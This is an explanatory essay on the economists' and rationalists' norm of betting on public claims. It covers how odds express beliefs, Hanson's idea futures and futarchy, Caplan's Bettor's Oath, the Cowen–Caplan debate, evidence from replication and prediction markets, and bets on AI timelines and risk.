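# Betting on Stated Beliefs: The Norm Among Economists and Rationalists, and Its Practice on AI

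## What a public bet is and how its odds express a belief

A public bet is a publicly announced wager between named people on a claim that at least one of them has made in public. Academics, bloggers and forecasters have made such bets on elections, metal prices, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The bets on AI concern how soon it will match human experts, what it will do to employment, and whether it will kill everyone. Some economists hold that people who make confident public claims should be willing to bet on them. The rationalist community, a loose network of people who write online about how to reason well, learned this norm from these economists. Other economists think the norm's supporters infer far more from a bet than is justified.

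*Non probabilistic betting* (Ben-Haim, 2016) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of "to bet" as staking money "in support of an affirmation or on the issue of a forecast", where "issue" means outcome. Most public bets are on forecasts, and the simplest can be stated in a sentence or two. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has bet publicly for about two decades. His *My Complete Bet Inventory* lists a January 2007 bet on whether the euro would survive. Each side staked $20, and Caplan would win if France, Germany and Italy still used the currency on December 31, 2010.

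The $20 is each man's stake, the amount he pays if he loses. The stakes may differ. In July 2007 Caplan bet $200 against $1 that the Republican politician Ron Paul would not become the next US president, and he won. The ratio of the stakes gives the odds, so the euro bet was at even odds (1:1) and the Ron Paul bet was at 200:1.

The terms of a bet are the written conditions for winning it, including the deadline and who judges the outcome. A third bet in Caplan's inventory, on whether the US government would recover the money from its 2008 bank rescue, depended on a single document, the White House budget office's 2013 report. Resolution is the decision, under the terms, that one side has won. A concession is a bettor's public admission of having lost. It sometimes comes before the deadline, when the bettor can already see how the bet will end.

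### From odds to a break-even probability

Suppose Anna says a new tram line in her city will open by the end of next year. Ben doubts it, and they bet $100 each. If Anna gives the opening a probability p, her expected winnings are $100 × p and her expected losses are $100 × (1 − p). She therefore expects to make money if p is above 0.5, break even if it is exactly 0.5, and lose money if it is lower.

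Now suppose Anna has called the opening a near certainty, so Ben asks for 4:1. Anna puts up $400 against his $100. Her expected winnings are still $100 × p, but her expected losses are $400 × (1 − p), and these cancel at p = 0.8. The general rule is short:

break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake)

Anna's break-even probability is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Ben's is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. Because Ben is betting against the tram line, his 20% is the chance that it fails to open. The two figures always add up to 100%. In the Ron Paul bet, Caplan's break-even probability was 200 ÷ 201, or about 99.5%.

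Odds can also be expressed as a price. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the example of a racegoer who bets $7 on a horse at odds of 4-to-1 against, and so stands to win $28 or lose $7. This is the same as buying 35 contracts at 20 cents each that pay $1 apiece if the horse wins. The price, 0.20, is the probability at which the bet breaks even. Philosophers call it the betting quotient, and they use "stake" for the whole pot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a bet as fair when its expected value is zero at the bettor's own probabilities.

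All of this assumes that the loser pays. If Anna thinks Ben is only 80% likely to pay his $100, the amount she can expect to collect if she wins at 4:1 falls to $80, and her break-even probability rises from 80% to 83%. At even odds, it rises from 50% to almost 56%.

### What accepting a bet reveals

If Anna cares about the money in the ordinary way, her acceptance at 4:1 shows that she thinks the opening is at least 80% likely. Nobody can tell from the bet whether she thinks it 81% or 99.9% likely. Ben's acceptance shows that he thinks the opening is at most 80% likely. He may well expect the tram line to open, with a probability of 70%, say, and still take the bet, because he stands to win four times what he risks. People in Ben's position are claiming only that the unlikely event is more likely than the odds imply, though they are easily misread as predicting it. A single loss is weak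 evidence against their judgement.

Even odds are a poor test of a very confident claim. A commentator who claims to be 99% certain and then bets $100 against $100 has backed only the view that the event is more likely than not.

A series of offers narrows the range. If Anna takes 4:1 but turns down 9:1, her probability presumably lies between the break-even points of 80% and 90%. The betting interpretation extends this idea into a definition of belief. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states it, a person believes a claim to degree x just in case she would pay up to £x for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true, and would sell the same bet for £x or more. The textbook rejects this definition for two reasons. People do not value bets purely by their average payoff, because an extra pound matters less to them the more they have. Placing a bet can also change the belief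 in question. Someone quite sure of buying no bets today would be foolish to pay even 10p for a bet that returns £1 if he buys none, because buying it would make him lose.

Refusing one side of a bet also doesn't mean favouring the other. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who built a theory of probability on betting, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later developed the doubt into a full theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. On a view like theirs, Anna might buy a $1 contract on the tram line for up to 60 cents, sell one only for 85 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between, so her refusal to buy at 70 cents would not show that she is pessimistic about the line.

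Even the one-sided bound depends on the proviso about money, since people who dislike risk, or who use a bet to offset another risk, can accept or refuse bets at odds that do not match their beliefs. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, points out that the other party may have private information, so their willingness to bet at given odds is evidence. If Ben offers Anna $400 against her $100 that the line will not open, she might reasonably wonder whether he works for the tram company. She may then lower her probability and refuse the bet, even though the probability she first stated was sincere.

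### How both sides can expect to gain

When two people assign different probabilities to an event, a bet looks favourable to both if its break-even probability falls between theirs. Aldous and Bruss give the example of friends who put the chance of some event at 20% and 30% and bet at the midpoint, 25%. With a pot of $100, the friend at 30% stakes $25 on the event and the friend at 20% stakes $75 against it. By their own estimates, the friend at 30% expects to gain 0.30 × $75 − 0.70 × $25 = $5, and the friend at 20% expects to gain 0.80 × $25 − 0.20 × $75 = $5.

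Su notes in *Risk-Free Betting on Different Beliefs* that whenever two people's probabilities differ, a third person can design bets that both expect to gain from and that guarantee himself a profit. Here, a middleman could sell the optimist a $1 contract for 27 cents and buy one from the sceptic for 23. Each friend would still expect to gain 3 cents, and the middleman would keep 4 cents whatever happens.

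The friends cannot both be right, of course, and between them the money only changes hands. Aldous and Bruss work out who gains on average if the price is always the midpoint, each person bets in proportion to the advantage they think they have, and neither person's errors lean consistently in one direction. The average gain to bettor A is then

κ × (σ_B² − σ_A²) ÷ 4

where σ_A and σ_B are the typical sizes of the two people's errors and κ sets the scale of their betting. The more accurate person wins money in the long run, even though no single event ever reveals its "true" probability. This is the mathematical core of the hope that betting sorts good judges from bad ones. Aldous and Bruss leave out unlikely events with very large consequences, however, because squared error is the wrong measure for them, and many of the catastrophes that people argue about are of exactly that sort.

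The midpoint also has a practical weakness, because it rewards lying. In *Even Odds*, Garrabrant (2014) imagines a man who is 99% sure of something arguing with a woman who puts it at 67%. The midpoint is 83%, so if he stakes $25 he can win about $5. If he claimed to be only 80% sure, the midpoint would fall to 73.5% and the same $25 could win him about $9. Garrabrant fixes this by making the size of the bet depend on the stated disagreement. If one person believes a claim with probability p, the other disbelieves it with probability q, and neither will risk more than d dollars, then the believer stakes d × (p² − (1 − q)²) and the doubter stakes d × (q² − (1 − p)²). With d at $25, the man stakes $13.28 and the woman $2.72. Those stakes still imply 83%, and each side expects to make $2.56. If the man now claims to be 80% sure, he gets better odds on a much smaller bet, and his true expected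 gain drops to about $1.66. Each person therefore does best by being honest, but most of the $50 they were willing to risk is never staked. One reader who introduced the formula in a betting thread reported that two prominent users gave it up because their bets were much smaller than they had expected. Most people haggle, or settle for even odds, as Caplan usually does.

In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Their trading sets the price, so they don't have to negotiate odds with each other, and readers commonly treat that price as a probability. Like the odds of a single bet, though, the price is a somewhat imprecise measure of belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) proved that, under simple assumptions, one can infer from the price only that the traders' average belief lies within an interval centred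 on it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that the price is usually close to that average in a broad class of models.

### Who bets, and who objects

The norm's best-known advocates and its best-known critic are all in the economics department at George Mason University. Caplan, Robin Hanson and Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet "a tax on bullshit", favour betting. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, does not. In July 2013 Art Carden asked the four of them on Twitter whether anyone would bet on there being a betting norm in ten years. He then realised that they would first have to agree on what such a norm would look like (Carden 2013).

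LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, describes itself as having "a culture of betting". Its *Betting* page indexes dozens of posts, including one from March 2023 in which Matthew Barnett conceded early a bet about AI timelines, meaning how soon AI will reach some very high level of ability. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, overlap heavily with the rationalists and have their own forum. According to the EA Forum's *Betting* page, people there bet to signal how strongly they hold a view, to find the point on which a debate turns, or to challenge a critic they consider insincere. Both forums host much of the argument over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and participants in that argument have begun to bet with each other. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) announces one such bet, with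 a deadline at the end of 2027.

Supporters and critics of betting disagree first about how much a bet shows. In *Bet On It*, Caplan argues that bets turn vague talk into precise statements and reveal how much people really disagree. He also argues that a long betting record is one of the best guides to a thinker's credibility. Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets, beliefs, and portfolios* (2013), compares small personal bets to sports loyalties, and would rather learn what people think from whom they marry and how they spend their money and time.

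Caplan and Cowen disagree about what to expect of people who decline to bet. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), Caplan writes that someone who refuses to bet knows, deep down, that he does not know what he is talking about. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan quotes Cowen, who understands the norm to mean that scholars should be ashamed if they do not bet publicly on their views, and fears that it would burden ideas in general. Caplan replies that it burdens people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

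Bets on AI raise problems that the euro bet did not. Someone who correctly bets on human extinction will not be around to collect, so the parties have to ask whether any schedule of payments can make the bet worth taking. "Artificial general intelligence", usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, has no agreed test. Bettors therefore need a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the disputed claim, and they may not find one that both sides accept. The loser also may not pay. Economist Scott Sumner gave this as a reason for not betting in a December 2024 Econlib post. He knows he would pay a stranger if he lost, but he can't be sure the stranger would pay him, and he sees that as tilting the odds against him.

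## The case for betting on what you say

The modern case for public bets began as a plan to reform science. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story when they should reward them for being right. Reviewers judge papers and grant proposals by what insiders think at the time, and an outsider whose idea is accepted decades later gets little reward. Once a scientific question becomes political, the media turn to the scientists most prone to exaggeration, and the public loses sight of what most experts think.

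Hanson wanted academics to stake their reputations on their claims. He wanted those who were right to gain more if they had sided with a minority, and those who were wrong to lose, since otherwise academics could gain by backing every claim. Bets already work this way, and Hanson found an early example from about 1651. Physicians whom the medical establishment had kept out of teaching challenged it to a wager of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals.

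Hanson also cited the example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of weather cycles. Corbyn was betting against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the official British forecasters. By Hanson's account, Corbyn made 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them, with an average return above 90% per bet, yet the forecasters still refused to make even a token bet with him.

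### How Hanson's market works

Hanson built his system, idea futures, from an ordinary bet. John bets Mary $5 at even odds that it will rain on Monday, and each hands $5 to a friend they both trust. Hanson replaces the friend with a bank, which sells anyone a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon pays $10 if it rains and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank always owes exactly $10 and takes no risk. Mary buys a pair and sells the rain coupon to John for $5. This leaves them both in the same position as the bet, but John can now sell his coupon to somebody else. A price of $3.20 for the rain coupon would imply a 32% chance of rain.

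Betting on a scientific dispute also requires a judge. Somebody writes down the possible answers, and a judging organisation agrees to choose between them by some date, which may be a century away. The judges can give a partial verdict. If they find 98% in favour of a claim, a $10 coupon on it pays $9.80. The judges take their fee from the coupons' value, up to a fixed percentage, so traders have a reason to sell before judging starts.

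Small markets hold too little money to pay a judge, so Hanson adds a lottery. Suppose a market holds $10, the fee can take at most 10% of it, and the judge charges $5. The organisers gamble the whole $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's fee. If they lose, every coupon is worthless, so nobody needs a verdict.

Hanson applied the scheme to Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Other scientists still called it impossible when he died in 1930. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he would be proved right. His opponents would have had to let that figure stand or bet enough to lower it, because ignoring or ridiculing him would not have changed the price.

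Such a market could also fund research. In another of Hanson's examples, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory plans to spend about $300,000 on measuring it. After the measurement, the laboratory puts the chance that the mass is above a certain threshold at 0.1% at most, while traders still put it at 4%. The laboratory quietly bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and starts selling its stake when the price has fallen to 0.7%, making $400,000.

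The later betting norm drew less on this machinery than on the manners Hanson thought should go with it. He wanted academics to attach at least a token bet to their claims, and public registries of bets to supply data for scoring people's judgement. He also thought it should not be rude to ask those who disagree with the market whether they have invested in proportion to their wealth and "the fuss they are making". Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005) quoted the proposal with approval, after the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine *New Scientist* began offering odds on five scientific breakthroughs.

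### Futarchy

Hanson later extended the idea from science to government. In *Futarchy*, he proposes a system whose slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters would decide what the country should aim for, and betting markets would determine which policies are likely to achieve it.

Elected representatives first define a measure of national welfare, such as GDP adjusted for things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. When somebody proposes a policy, traders bet on the measure's future value in two markets, one that counts if the government adopts the policy and one that counts if it doesn't. The organisers cancel the bets in the market whose condition isn't met and return the money.

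Suppose a contract pays $1 for each point on the welfare measure. Traders pay $62 for it in the "adopt" market and $60 in the "don't adopt" market, so they expect welfare to be two points higher with the policy than without it. If the gap is clear enough, the policy becomes law. Officials measure welfare some years later and pay holders of "adopt" contracts accordingly. Anyone who thought the policy harmful could have sold contracts at $62 and would profit if welfare were below 62 points.

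Hanson's argument depends on three judgements. The first is that governments often adopt bad policies even though some people understand why they are bad. The second is that speculative markets are unusually good at collecting what such people know, because those who know little either stay away or lose their money. As evidence, he cites orange juice futures, which improved on government weather forecasts in Florida, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard, which beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. The third is that people can tell a flourishing country from a miserable one after the fact, well enough to settle a bet.

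However, the two prices do not quite measure what the policy would do. If a government tends to pass emergency spending plans when it privately expects a recession, traders will expect low welfare whenever such a plan passes, even if the plan helps. Hanson's rule ties adoption to the prices, which leaves officials less room to act on private knowledge, but traders must still guess what else would be true if the policy passed.

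### Nate Silver's offer and the tax on bullshit

Hanson wanted institutions, but the slogan that made betting a matter of personal honesty came out of a quarrel over the 2012 US presidential election. The statistician Nate Silver ran the blog FiveThirtyEight for the *New York Times*, and his model made Barack Obama a clear favourite. Joe Scarborough, an MSNBC host, complained that Silver and one other pollster were alone in their certainty. On November 1 Silver offered to bet him $1,000 on the result, with the money going to charity. HuffPost (2012) reported that Scarborough suggested they both simply give to the Red Cross, and that Silver responded by doubling the bet. Silver said he was asking Scarborough "to put some integrity behind" his criticism.

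Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, agreed with Silver about the statistics but called the wager a bad idea. According to Mediaite's *NY Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’*, she thought it unsuitable for someone the public saw as a Times journalist, and feared it would help critics portray him as a partisan. Rieder (2012) defended the offer in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, published in the *American Journalism Review*.

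Obama won, but accounts differ on whether there had been a bet. HuffPost (2012) wrote two weeks after the election that Scarborough had lost one, and that he mentioned a donation to hurricane relief in Silver's name. University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* says Scarborough refused the bet and Silver gave $1,000 to charity. HuffPost's account fits poorly with Scarborough's counter-offer to donate regardless of who won. Refusing wouldn't show that he was insincere, because he was objecting to Silver's certainty, and someone who thinks an election is a coin toss has nothing to gain from a bet at even odds.

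Tabarrok defended Silver the day after the offer, in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He answered the charge of partisanship by pointing out that Silver did not need to bet on Obama. Silver's model implied odds of between 3:1 and 4:1, or a probability of 75% to 80%, that Obama would win. At those odds, Silver should have been willing to take either side of a modest bet, and could have let a coin toss decide which.

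Tabarrok went further and thought the *Times* should require Silver and other pundits to bet on their beliefs. He proposed a "blind trust bet" so that they would have no reason to favour one outcome. The paper would hold back part of Silver's salary and bet it at the odds his model implied, choosing the side at random. Silver would learn which side he had been on only after the election. Tabarrok argued that this would leave Silver indifferent to who won and very interested in being accurate.

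The scheme does the first of these things better than the second. Suppose Silver privately believes Obama has a 75% chance of winning but publishes 85%, and the paper buys contracts that pay $1. A contract on Obama costs 85 cents and is worth 75 by Silver's own estimate, while one on his opponent, Mitt Romney, costs 15 cents and is worth 25. Silver expects to lose 10 cents on Obama or gain 10 on Romney, so if a coin toss decides which contract he gets, exaggerating costs him nothing on average. It makes his pay slightly more variable, so it would deter him only if he disliked risk. Letting a critic choose the side would give him a stronger reason to be honest, because the critic would assign him Obama and he would expect to lose 10 cents on each contract.

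Tabarrok's slogan contains two claims, which he separated in a July 2013 post on Marginal Revolution. The first is that people who talk bullshit are more likely to lose their bets. If a pundit says an event is 90% likely but privately thinks it's a toss-up, betting at his stated odds means staking $90 to win $10, and by his own estimate he loses $40 on average. Someone who believes the 90% expects to break even. Willingness to bet therefore signals honest belief, because betting costs honest people less.

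Accepting a bet is a weaker signal that someone is right than that they are sincere. If the true chance is 50%, a pundit who sincerely believes it is 90% also loses $40 on average, but he doesn't expect to, so he accepts the bet willingly. The bet taxes error even when the speaker is sincere.

The second claim is that betting acts as a tax on bullshit and so reduces its supply, because people who expect someone to challenge them to a bet will think harder and speak more precisely. Tabarrok quotes the blogger Adam Ozimek, who observed that many bloggers convey an attitude towards a view without making a specific criticism of it. Agreeing on the terms of a bet forces people to be specific, even if they never place it.

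But pundits can avoid the tax by declining to bet, so it can reduce the supply of bullshit only if they lose something by refusing, such as the respect of their readers. The argument about incentives therefore depends on a norm that people ought to bet on what they say.

### The Bettor's Oath

Bryan Caplan had written such a rule six months before Silver's offer. Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) borrows its style from the oath of the Night's Watch in the television series *Game of Thrones*. Those who take it promise to bet on what they say, to make conditional as well as unconditional bets, and to give probabilities whenever someone asks. They must declare any reservations when they make a bet, rather than after losing it. Losers must admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest that they were "really right", and winners must not shame them. Caplan ends by giving a 3% probability that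 something in the oath is wrong. A reader asked for odds of 32:1, which is about what that probability implies.

The oath is milder than its reputation because an oath-taker who is challenged may bet on his words, refine them or recant. Somebody who replies "I put that too strongly" has kept the oath without betting. An oath-taker breaks it only by repeating the original claim and refusing to bet on it.

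One reader immediately objected that on almost any topic somebody knows more than the person offering to bet, so an open offer will mainly attract the people most likely to win. Another answered that this is the purpose of the rule, because people should keep quiet on subjects where they would not dare to bet against the experts. A third worried that if betting were common, knowledgeable people might argue badly on purpose to lure others into bets, which would make public debate worse.

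Caplan's view of people who don't bet hardened. In *The Silence of the Bets*, a 2013 post on Bet On It, he wrote that the norm separates serious thinkers, who measure their words, from frivolous ones, who exaggerate and then claim that events vindicated them. He believed that frivolous thinkers vastly outnumber serious ones and that the norm would spur them to silence themselves. By January 2016, he was calling people who don't bet knaves, in a post on Econlib (2016) that described the most profound way he had changed his mind and credited Hanson with the change.

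That claim is much stronger than Tabarrok's, which requires only that bets tend to cost insincere people more. Caplan infers bad character from an individual's refusal to bet. In a 2013 exchange that Carden preserved, a Twitter user asked why the supporters of betting didn't bet more, and Caplan answered that getting wrong people to bet is "like pulling teeth". But the people he challenged would also be reluctant if they thought they were right and disliked his terms.

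Readers of the 2016 post disagreed about why losing a bet would matter to Caplan, given how small his stakes were. One thought the real penalty was public humiliation, so the sum of money was unimportant. Another replied that Caplan had protected himself from humiliation by banning shaming in his own oath. The second reader has a point, but the oath still requires losers to admit defeat in public, and anyone can look up a recorded loss years later.

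Supporters also had to explain why they wanted bets when most people already have money in investments. Tyler Cowen had suggested that commentators might reveal their portfolios. Caplan (2009) replied that a portfolio combines too many questions. Someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the economy's resilience and the price of risk all at once, and only as they affect share prices. Four years later, Tabarrok made the point more generally, arguing that there are far more possible futures than assets, so investments can reveal only a few coarse beliefs.

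### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Hanson had long sought readers outside economics. *Idea Futures* presented his scheme to readers of *Extropy*, a magazine about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, freezing bodies for later revival and similar subjects. In 2006 he started the blog Overcoming Bias, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky became its other main writer. Yudkowsky's posts there supplied much of the founding material for LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Many of the blog's readers, who were used to treating an offer to bet as a normal part of an argument, followed him to the new site.

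Hanson knew that most intellectuals did not share this attitude. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, he argued that betting norms would reduce insincere claims and give listeners more accurate beliefs. Intellectuals have long understood that, other things being equal, people bet more on what they believe more strongly. He was therefore puzzled that so few groups respect bets as a sign of confidence, and supposed that something else must count against bets.

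By the 2012 election the slogan was circulating among people close to LessWrong. Discover's *Nate Silver Will Tax Your Crap* quoted Tabarrok and described pressing readers who doubted the polls to bet, to the point of having "come close to harassing them". LessWrong users discussed the objections too. The post *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* drew attention to the economist Noah Smith's argument about bets that offset other risks. Smith had illustrated the argument by betting with two people so that he could not lose. Tabarrok accepted the example but doubted that it was typical, since most personal bets have no close match in any other market. He had once bet Caplan on how a particular expert would answer a question, and it is hard to see how either could have hedged that.

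### What replication markets found

Hanson's original proposal was eventually tested on real science. Anna Dreber, an economist in Stockholm, was in a bar with her husband and their roommate, Thomas Pfeiffer, talking about a psychology finding that she thought was cute but probably untrue. Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper, according to the journalist Ed Yong, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015). Large teams were starting to repeat published experiments, usually with more participants, to see which results would appear again, or "replicate", and this gave the three of them a convenient set of questions to bet on.

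*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first answered a survey about how likely each finding was to replicate. They then received tokens and traded, usually for two weeks, contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. Afterwards the organisers exchanged the researchers' earned tokens for money. A closing price or survey average of 0.50 or more counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

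| Project | Findings | Share that replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets did well overall compared with a forecaster who always predicted failure, who would have been right about half the time. But the traders were too optimistic. Their average price was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. In the economics project, the market and the survey were each right 61% of the time, no better than predicting that every finding would replicate.

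The seven-point lead over the survey is the closest these data come to showing an effect of betting, but it is hard to interpret. The same people gave both sets of forecasts, but when they traded, they could earn money, see what others thought, and put more tokens on the findings they felt surest about. Any of these could have improved the result. The tokens were also a gift, so unlike people who make public bets, the traders could not lose their own money.

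Later projects do not show the same lead. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists $50 each in tokens to trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The market resembled futarchy on a small scale, because the team used the prices to choose which studies to repeat. It would repeat the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. It also had to choose two of the others at random and scale up the payoffs on them, since traders would otherwise have ignored studies that looked unlikely to be chosen. Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A survey predicted the results about as well as the market.

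In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), the survey was slightly more accurate than the final market price, with 72% of its forecasts correct against 69%. The organisers had set each opening price from the original study's p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could have produced the result. Those opening prices were right 76% of the time, so trading did not improve the forecasts and may have made them slightly worse. The margins of error are wide enough that all of these methods may be equally accurate.

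This gives some support to a doubt that Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raised early on. The only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and few people who bet on replications will have done so. Traders do know something, or their prices would not track the results as well as they do. But any careful reader of the original paper may be able to supply much of that knowledge without a market.

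### Whether real money matters

The cleanest comparison of forecasts with and without money at risk comes from American football. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, followed 208 professional games on two exchanges in the autumn of 2003. Traders on TradeSports bet their own money, about $7,500 per contract in total, while those on NewsFutures bet play money that the site gave away. The researchers recorded the last price for each game before noon on game day.

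The two exchanges were almost equally accurate. Favourites won 65.9% of the time on TradeSports, at an average price of 65.1, and 66.8% of the time on NewsFutures, at an average price of 65.6. The average error, which is the probability the market gave the losing team, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. Three other measures showed no significant difference either.

The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest. The contest gave each entrant 100 − 400 × q² points per game, where q was the probability placed on the team that lost. A forecaster who gave a team a 90% chance gained 96 points if it won and lost 224 if it didn't, while one who gave it 60% gained 36 or lost 44. Christoph Siemroth reports that the two markets finished sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000 entrants.

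Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to the rich, who may owe their wealth to luck or an unrelated skill. Traders can get rich in play money only by forecasting well. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

The richest play-money traders could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The experiment therefore compares a risk of loss with a chance of prizes and prestige, and has no group that traded with nothing to gain or lose. Football is also an easy subject for amateurs, since reporters cover every team in detail. Money might matter more where information is harder to find. Servan-Schreiber worked for the company that ran the play-money exchange, though the scores are simple enough for others to check. More than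 a decade later, in a comment that Econlib (2017) reprinted, he said there was still very little data to support the belief that real-money markets do better.

### From markets to bets between two people

Supporters of the norm often cite the success of prediction markets, as Tabarrok did when he defended small bets in 2013. Much of that success comes from having many traders, who bring different information, make errors that partly cancel, and choose the questions on which they think they have an edge. A bet between two people has none of these advantages. Hanson called it "a very thin market", and its odds may reflect little more than who haggled better.

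Another disadvantage of even odds is that they pay the same for a bold idea as for a safe one. Hanson had wanted rewards to depend on how unusual a claim was, but economists and bloggers tend to bet at even odds. A reader of Overcoming Bias, who disliked the whole idea of intellectuals betting on their theories, pointed out that a market at least pays more to those who were right when nearly everyone else was wrong.

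The football result suggests that bets of $20 or $100 can be meaningful, though critics often dismiss them as too small. The play-money traders forecast well with only rank and a few prizes at stake, and a named person who might have to concede in public probably has at least as much reason to take care. By the same reasoning, however, the cash may be unnecessary. A commentator who publishes probabilities and lets others score them, as in the football contest, also risks looking foolish, and doesn't need to find an opponent first.

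None of these experiments bears on Tabarrok's claim that betting reduces the supply of bullshit, because the traders were not pundits and had made no public claims they might have wanted to soften. A test would have to compare what the same commentators write when they expect to be challenged to bet and when they don't.

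## The case against reading a refusal to bet as insincerity

Caplan's view that people who refuse to bet are insincere led to a long argument in March 2009 over a bet that never took place. Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist, had doubted the Obama administration's growth forecasts, and Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, attacked him for it. Mankiw offered Krugman a bet on the forecasts, and Krugman ignored him. Caplan responded on Econlib (2009) that he dreamed of a day when people had more contempt for those who refuse to bet than for those who bet and lose.

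Cowen answered that nobody has a duty to bet. The two resumed the argument in July 2013, when Tabarrok, Hanson and several other bloggers joined in. Most of the serious objections to the norm came up in these two exchanges.

### A tax on ideas

Cowen had called a duty to bet a tax on ideas. In a 2009 follow-up on Marginal Revolution, he pointed out that even keen bettors bet on only a few of their views, and he saw nothing wrong with betting on none. He argued that scholars can show their commitment to the truth in other ways, such as by how they conduct their research, and that money may even be the wrong signal, as when a man gives his wife cash for Valentine's Day. He added that very few of the scientists who had influenced him most had bet publicly, and guessed that most would have thought it a publicity stunt.

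A norm of betting on beliefs would probably do the most harm to new ideas. One Econlib reader, citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, argued that the concepts of a young science are too vague to produce claims people can bet on. Another, commenting on Econlib (2016), thought betting favours people who expect things to return to normal and discourages the speculation that sometimes leads to discovery.

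Caplan's reply, that the tax falls only on people who refuse to back down, answers much of the objection, since someone who says "perhaps 30%" has little to retract. It works less well for famous people. In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado noted that he was "frequently bombarded with belligerent or offbeat challenges", and that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as he did. Responding to a challenge by refining or withdrawing a claim takes time even if nobody bets. Dourado also suspected that a betting norm would intimidate people into repeating conventional views. He thought this would be a loss, because some poorly founded claims turn out to be true.

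In 2013 Cowen pointed out that science, journalism and corporate innovation had long succeeded mostly without small personal bets. Hanson replied in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, that existing institutions deserve some deference but surely aren't the best possible. If a restaurant seemed to be hiding something from an inspector, he wrote, the inspector would suspect a selfish motive, and people should be equally suspicious of anyone who evades incentives to be accurate. But a scholar who publishes her data and arguments and then declines to bet has hidden, at most, how confident she is.

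### Investments as the real bets

Cowen also argued that scholars already bet through their investments. Caplan had replied that a portfolio bundles too many questions together, and he tested this by describing his own on Econlib (2009). He saved about 30% of his after-tax income, was paying off a 30-year mortgage as slowly as possible, and kept all his liquid savings in international share index funds. When he asked readers what he was betting on, they suggested that he was betting against hyperinflation, a global catastrophe, a wealth tax and ever having to flee Virginia. One thought he was just well paid and had little else to spend the money on. None of this showed whether he expected the bank bailouts to lose money, a question on which he was seeking a bet.

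In the July 2013 Econlib post that restarted the argument, Caplan added that most people rarely touch their portfolios. He wrote that Cowen changes his mind "a hundred times a day" but had not changed his investment strategy in years. Caplan attributed this to mental accounting, the habit of treating each financial decision separately. People choosing a pension fund may give inflation some thought, but when they bet on inflation they think about little else. Caplan concluded that a normal person who refuses to bet is being "shifty as a weasel".

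Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that he adjusts his exposure to the future by changing how much he spends and how he uses his time, so he has no need to trade shares. He also accused Caplan of contradicting himself. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality holds that people think more carefully when they personally have more to lose from being wrong. Cowen argued that, on this theory, it is odd to look for someone's real beliefs in a $100 bet rather than in what they do with their life savings. Caplan had answered this in an earlier Econlib post, arguing that a bet gives people more to lose from being wrong about one particular question, and that on most political questions they otherwise have almost nothing to lose.

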